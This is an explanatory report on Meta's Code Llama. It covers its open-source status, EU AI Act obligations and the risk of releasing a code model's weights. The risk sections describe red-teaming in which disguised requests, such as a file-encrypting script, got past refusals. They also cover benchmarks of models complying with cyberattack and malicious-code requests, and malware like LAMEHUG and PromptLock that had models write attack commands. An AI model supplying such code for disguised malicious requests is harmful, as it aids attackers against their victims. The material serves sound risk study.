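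Code Llama fails the Open Source AI Definition on its license, its data and its code. Meta could have fixed the data problem without publishing everything. The definition lets developers withhold data they can't legally share if they describe it in detail, and for public data it requires a list of what they used and where to get it. Most of Code Llama's added training data was public, so such a list would have covered most of it. Some critics consider the definition too lenient and want it to require all the training data.

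Volunteers who tested the definition concluded that Llama 2 doesn't pass, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*. The Initiative stresses that these results are not certifications, and the published list doesn't mention Code Llama. Five models or model families did pass, including CrystalCoder, a text and code model from the research group LLM360, so a code model can meet the standard. But Meta is right that none of the five was among the strongest models of its day.

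### Other code models

BigCode, a research community, released StarCoder in May 2023. *StarCoder* (2023) describes an Open Responsible AI Model license that restricts how people may use the model, so the license fails criterion 6, as Meta's policy does. But BigCode documented its training data and published all the code for building the model. The Initiative's volunteers thought that the successor, StarCoder2, would probably pass the AI definition if BigCode changed the license. A new license alone would not be enough for Code Llama to pass.

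The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Coder in 2024. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) lists the license of its 14B and 32B Instruct versions as Apache 2.0, which the Initiative approves. Apache 2.0 has no user threshold, no list of prohibited uses and no restriction on outputs. A penetration-testing firm could fine-tune one of these models on exploits without asking Alibaba, subject only to the law. But an approved license alone doesn't meet the AI definition, which also requires the training code and data information.

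### Why the label matters in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to write technical documentation and give information to companies that build on their models. Developers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Open-source models are exempt from these duties unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

*Maybe Meta's Llama claims to be open source* (Willison, 2025) discusses a theory that this exemption is one reason Meta insists on the label. It can't be the whole explanation, because Zuckerberg was already calling Llama's license open source in July 2023, a year before the EU published the final Act. Lawmakers were debating the Act by then, though.

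In April 2025, 31 members of the European Parliament asked the European Commission to rule out licenses like Meta's. In their letter, *Mislabelling of Open Source AI*, they complained that Meta forbids people from using Llama to train other AI systems. Meta had dropped that ban for new models nine months earlier, so the complaint described Code Llama's license better than Meta's license at the time.

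The Commission largely gave them what they wanted that July. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list restrictions that disqualify a license from the exemption, including "usage restrictions triggered by user scale thresholds", such as requiring extra licensing for companies above a certain number of monthly active users. The guidelines don't name Meta, but this restriction closely matches Section 2. The output clause would probably disqualify the license too, because the Commission expects a license to allow use with hardly any restrictions beyond attribution and redistribution terms.

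The way Meta distributes Code Llama may also disqualify it from the exemption, which covers only models that developers don't monetize. The Commission treats requiring personal data as monetization unless the data is used only for the model's security. Meta's Hugging Face page asks visitors for contact details before they can download Code Llama, so Meta would have to show that it uses those details only for that purpose.

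The Commission allows more restrictions on use than the Initiative does. It accepts safety terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the terms are proportionate and based on objective criteria. A ban on malware would probably qualify, but a ban on everything "related to" the military might be too broad. If Meta had removed Section 2 and the output clause and trimmed its use policy, the license might have met the Commission's conditions while still failing criterion 6 of the Open Source Definition.

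All this affects Code Llama only if it counts as a general-purpose model. The Commission's rough test is whether a model generates language, which includes code, and took more than 10²³ operations to train. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). For the 70B model, which Meta trained on a trillion tokens of mostly code, this gives about 4.2 × 10²³, which exceeds the threshold even without Llama 2's original training. Including that training, the total is still well below 10²⁵, the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Meta could argue that Code Llama is too specialized, since the Commission excludes models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, and Meta described it in its announcement as inappropriate "as a foundation model for other tasks". That argument would be harder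 to make for the Instruct models, which can also hold a conversation in English.

The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice would make the final ruling on any of these questions. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act. If Code Llama is a general-purpose model, Meta will then have to publish a summary of its training data, a requirement that applies even to models with a genuine open-source license.

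## How risky did outsiders judge the release of a code model's weights to be?

Much of the safety evidence about Code Llama came from Meta, so outsiders judging the release had to start with the company's own tests. Reporters in August 2023 worried more about flawed or copied code than about criminal use. The most careful academic framework of the period gives reasons to think that Code Llama added little danger, but that judgment depended on the models' limited abilities.

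### Meta's own evidence

Meta ran three red-teaming exercises with 25 of its employees, including specialists in malware and offensive security. According to Rozière and colleagues, the testers looked closely at requests that leave a harmful purpose unstated. Code Llama refused to help write ransomware, for example, but agreed to write a script that encrypts every file in a user's home directory. Such a script can keep someone's files private or lock a victim out of their own. Better safety training would be of limited help here, because the model receives the request without the reason for it.

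Some specialists doubted that this mattered much. One pointed out that scripts and finished malware are easy to find on public websites and hacking forums, and wrote that "the barrier is not typically writing the malware code itself". The same specialist thought that the language models of the day could not write advanced malware, and that security tools would easily catch what they did produce. Another agreed that "producing source code isn't the actual gap", but saw some risk in an unskilled attacker going back and forth with a model until a script works.

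Meta also compared Code Llama with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. It used Llama 2's safety reward model, which was trained to grade answers for safety, to score both models' responses to the red teamers' prompts asking for malicious code. Code Llama tended to score better, and Meta announced that the model had "answered with safer responses". The announcement describes the prompts as having "clear intent", but according to the paper some were slightly disguised. The paper graphs only the distribution of scores, which doesn't show how often either model supplied working malware.

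Using a reward model as the judge probably favored Code Llama. Meta had fine-tuned the Instruct models on dialogues from Llama 2's development, and a reward model had selected many of the answers in them. This trained Code Llama, but not GPT-3.5 Turbo, to give the kind of answer that such a model scores highly. A reward model also grades a program's text without running it, so its scores can't distinguish a dangerous program from a broken one.

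Only the Instruct models had this safety tuning. On ToxiGen, a test for hateful language, the 34B base model produced toxic text 17.62% of the time and the 34B Instruct model 0.00%. The gap gives some idea of how much safety depended on tuning that users could avoid by using a base model, or undo with further fine-tuning, though ToxiGen doesn't test for malware.

The paper's safety table includes no model larger than 34B, even though Meta later revised the paper to cover the 70B models. The 70B Instruct model solved 67.8% of the HumanEval exercises, against 41.5% for the 34B Instruct model. The table therefore omits the strongest coding model in the family, which is presumably the one an attacker would want.

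### Reactions in August 2023

In its announcement, Meta argued that openness would make code models safer, because the whole community could evaluate them, find problems and fix vulnerabilities.

Reporters who raised concerns focused mostly on ordinary programmers. TechCrunch's article, as summarized in Best of AI's *Meta releases Code Llama, a code-generating AI model* (2023), cited research suggesting that engineers who use AI tools are more likely to introduce security flaws. It also mentioned legal doubts about training on copyrighted code and noted that Meta placed few restrictions on developers beyond banning malicious use.

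ITPro's *Meta just released its answer to GitHub Copilot, and it's free* came closer to addressing the release of weights. It recalled that the original LLaMA's weights had leaked in March 2023 and that some experts had feared they could boost cybercrime. But it reported those fears only about LLaMA. For Code Llama, it quoted Meta's claim of "safer responses" without challenging it. It presented local use as an advantage for companies with sensitive code, which is true, but the same privacy also protects people who misuse the model.

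Gizmodo was a little more skeptical, calling Meta's emphasis on safety "interesting" given that researchers had already manipulated ChatGPT and Google's Bard into writing malicious code. Both were closed models, so keeping weights private apparently didn't prevent this kind of misuse.

### What later tests measured

In December 2023, Meta published CyberSecEval, the benchmark for insecure code and cyberattack requests that its guide later recommended. Although this evidence comes from Meta itself, the results were less favorable than those the company had announced in August.

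To test how often models suggest insecure code, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023), in *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL*, searched open-source projects for lines that matched any of 189 insecure coding patterns. They gave each model either the ten lines before the insecure one to continue or a written request for similar code, then checked its output against the same patterns. Across seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families, 30% of the suggestions were insecure. For Code Llama's 34B Instruct model, the figure was about 25%. Models that were better at coding generally suggested insecure code more often, perhaps because they had learned more of the insecure patterns in their training data.

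These figures don't measure how often flaws occur in everyday programming, because every test came from a place where a human programmer had already written insecure code. They still support TechCrunch's concern about careless use, but publishing the weights has little to do with that problem, since a programmer can accept a bad suggestion from a hosted model just as easily.

The attack tests are more directly relevant to misuse. Bhatt and colleagues wrote 1,000 requests covering ten categories in a standard catalog of attackers' methods, and collected three answers to each. They set aside clear refusals, used a Llama 2 chat model to explain how each remaining answer might help an attacker, and then used the 13B Code Llama to classify the answer as malicious or not. On average, the models complied with 53% of requests (52% elsewhere in the paper). The Code Llama models complied more often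 than the Llama 2 models. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that they were better at coding and had possibly received less safety training. Less safety training would fit poorly with the earlier paper's claim that Meta had not compromised on safety.

A Meta model again judged the answers, and this time a Code Llama model helped grade those from the Code Llama family. But the researchers also checked 465 answers by hand and found that 94% of the answers the system flagged were helpful to attackers, and that it caught 84% of the helpful ones. This check makes the scoring more credible than in the August comparison.

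Compliance is harder to interpret, because several of the sample requests come from a supposed researcher or security tester who asks for "benign" code, and a penetration-testing firm would want a model to answer those. Bhatt and colleagues also contradict themselves about such ambiguous requests. In their list of findings, they report that models refused these requests more often, but their breakdown by category suggests the opposite, which matches the red teamers' experience with the encryption script. Bhatt and colleagues did not test whether the answers could be combined into a complete attack.

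Other researchers found that models often failed to refuse malicious requests. *RMCBench* (2024) tested eleven models on 473 requests for malicious code, and the models refused 28.71% of them on average. They refused 40.36% of requests that described a program in words, but only 11.52% of requests to complete or translate existing malicious code. These averages cover all eleven models, so they are a better guide to the field than to Code Llama. The 11.52% figure is still a bad sign for any code model, because completing existing code is one of the main uses of such models.

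*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of thirteen sets of malicious-code prompts, points out that Meta reported no statistic on how well raters agreed in the first CyberSecEval release. The requests are so ambiguous that two security experts might well disagree about which answers were harmful.

### How much danger did Code Llama add?

If many models help with such requests, a compliance rate doesn't show how much harm a particular release adds. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what closed models and existing technology, such as web search, already make possible. The paper's 25 authors include Joelle Pineau of Meta and Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative, who had taken different sides over whether Meta's models were open source.

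Their framework has six steps. They applied it to a related threat, the automated search for software vulnerabilities, but said that malware needs its own analysis. The table below applies the steps to malware written with Code Llama in 2023.

| Step | What it asks | Malware written with Code Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Threat identification | Who would misuse the model, and how? | An unskilled attacker asks it for a malicious script |
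| Existing risk | How much of this happens without open models? | A lot, since ready-made malware is easy to find |
| Existing defenses | What already protects people? | Security software, which one red teamer expected to catch generated code easily |
| Evidence of marginal risk | What does the open release add? | Meta's tests didn't measure this |
| Ease of defense | Can defenders adapt? | Partly, since they can use code models to find and fix flaws |
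| Uncertainty and assumptions | What could change the answer? | Stronger models, or attackers who become better at using them |

The fourth step matters most, and the answer depends on what Code Llama is compared with. BigCode's StarCoder was already available to download, and its best HumanEval score in Meta's comparison was 40.8%. The best Code Llama model of August 2023 scored 53.7%, a useful but moderate improvement for an attacker who wanted to run a model privately.

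Code Llama was similar in ability to ChatGPT but had much less oversight. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that oversight makes closed models safe, because their safeguards also fail and a company can't easily tell a criminal looking for vulnerabilities from a security engineer doing the same.

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk for vulnerability detection to be low. Attackers already had automated tools for finding flaws, defenders could use the same models, and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models this way. Their conclusion rests on the assumptions that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and that stronger models won't greatly change the balance between attack and defense.

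The risk from malware written with the 2023 models also seems low, but that estimate rests more on the availability of other malware than on anything Meta tested. A better experiment would have compared how far inexperienced people got on a realistic task in a closed test environment, half of them using Code Llama and half using only a search engine.

The people who warned about open release had gaps in their evidence too. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues raised the possibility of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, among other misuses. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven misuse studies, including this one, against their framework. They found six incomplete, and found that the cybersecurity analysis by Seger and colleagues lacked evidence of marginal risk. They added that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily flawed, but it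 doesn't by itself establish that open models increase the danger.

### A release that nobody can undo

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't recall them if its estimate of marginal risk proves too low. If OpenAI discovers a new criminal use for a hosted model, it can restrict or withdraw the model. With Code Llama, Meta could only stop offering new downloads. People had downloaded Llama models over 100 million times by December 2023, according to Meta's *Introducing Purple Llama for Safe and Responsible AI Development* (2023).

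For Code Llama alone, this objection has limited force. Its weights stay the same while security tools improve. People may find ways to get better results from an old model, but an attacker in 2026 has little reason to choose Code Llama over newer models that are also free to download.

The objection is stronger against a policy of releasing one model after another. If a developer publishes each new model because it is only slightly more dangerous than those already available, each release raises the baseline for the next, and several small increases can add up to a large one. None of the framework's six steps adds up these increases. Code Llama improved quickly enough to make this more than a theoretical worry. Five months after the first release, the 70B Instruct model scored slightly higher on HumanEval than the 67.0% OpenAI had reported for the original GPT-4.

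In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence at the time didn't justify restricting open weights, but it didn't rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

### Malware that used open-weights models

Two discoveries in 2025 showed more clearly what misuse might look like. In July, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described LAMEHUG, malware that attackers had emailed to Ukrainian officials. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group associated with Russian military intelligence. On an infected computer, LAMEHUG sent task descriptions to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder and ran the commands the model wrote in reply. The commands collected files and information about the computer, something a competent attacker could have programmed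 in advance.

LAMEHUG also relied on a hosted copy of the model, which it reached through Hugging Face, so a company could still cut off the attackers' access even though the model's weights were open. The red teamers' 2023 judgment holds up fairly well here, since writing the commands was probably not the obstacle for the attackers.

PromptLock, ransomware reported that August by the security company ESET, was closer to what critics of open release had feared. It used a local copy of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weights model from OpenAI, to write scripts as it ran, and no hosting provider could have switched that copy off. But PromptLock turned out to be a research prototype from New York University, and ESET had not seen it used in a real attack. The prototype showed that the technique was feasible, but not whether criminals would gain much from it.

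### Stronger models and stricter tests

The low risk estimates of 2023 assumed fairly weak models, and developers have since published the weights of much more capable ones. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe many of the same problems as Kapoor and colleagues, including lost oversight and safeguards that users can remove. Concordia AI, an AI safety organization, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, a Chinese developer that has released open models, so hostility to openness doesn't explain these concerns. The framework cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk.

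Tse and colleagues recommend a stricter standard than any Meta publicly applied to Code Llama. A developer of a hosted model can count on monitoring and access controls to catch some misuse after release. Tse and colleagues argue that a developer of an open-weights model can't, and should therefore treat lower levels of dangerous ability as a reason for concern before release.

They also expect hardware to limit who can misuse the most advanced open models, because running and fine-tuning the largest ones takes a lot of computing power and expertise. That limit did not apply to Code Llama, whose 7B version could run on a single graphics processor, but Code Llama also had far less capability that anyone could misuse.

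Meta's approach also changed. In its February 2025 Frontier AI Framework, Meta said it would not release a system it rated as high risk in areas such as cybersecurity until it had reduced the risk. When it launched Muse Spark in April 2026, it kept the model proprietary but promised future open models (Ars Technica, *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark*, 2026).

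By August Meta was releasing weights again. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) describes the launch of Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough for a laptop, and a promise to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Zuckerberg argued that American open models needed to compete with Chinese ones and that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Meta would not say whether it would open the newer Muse Spark 1.3. Its reasons could as easily be commercial as safety-related, since Meta can charge for a model that nobody else can host.

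Meta published the 1.2 weights on 15 October 2026 under the name Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion parameters, more than eleven times as many as the largest Code Llama, yet it can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). This weakens the hope that hardware requirements will keep most people from using advanced open models, although fine-tuning such a model takes more hardware than running it.

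Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because its weights would be public, and reported that the model met the release thresholds in its newer Superintelligence Scaling Framework. This is more demanding than comparing Code Llama's answers with ChatGPT's. But Meta released the weights with detailed results in the model card and a full evaluation report still to come. If outsiders find a serious problem in that report, they can warn people about it, but Meta can't recall the weights.
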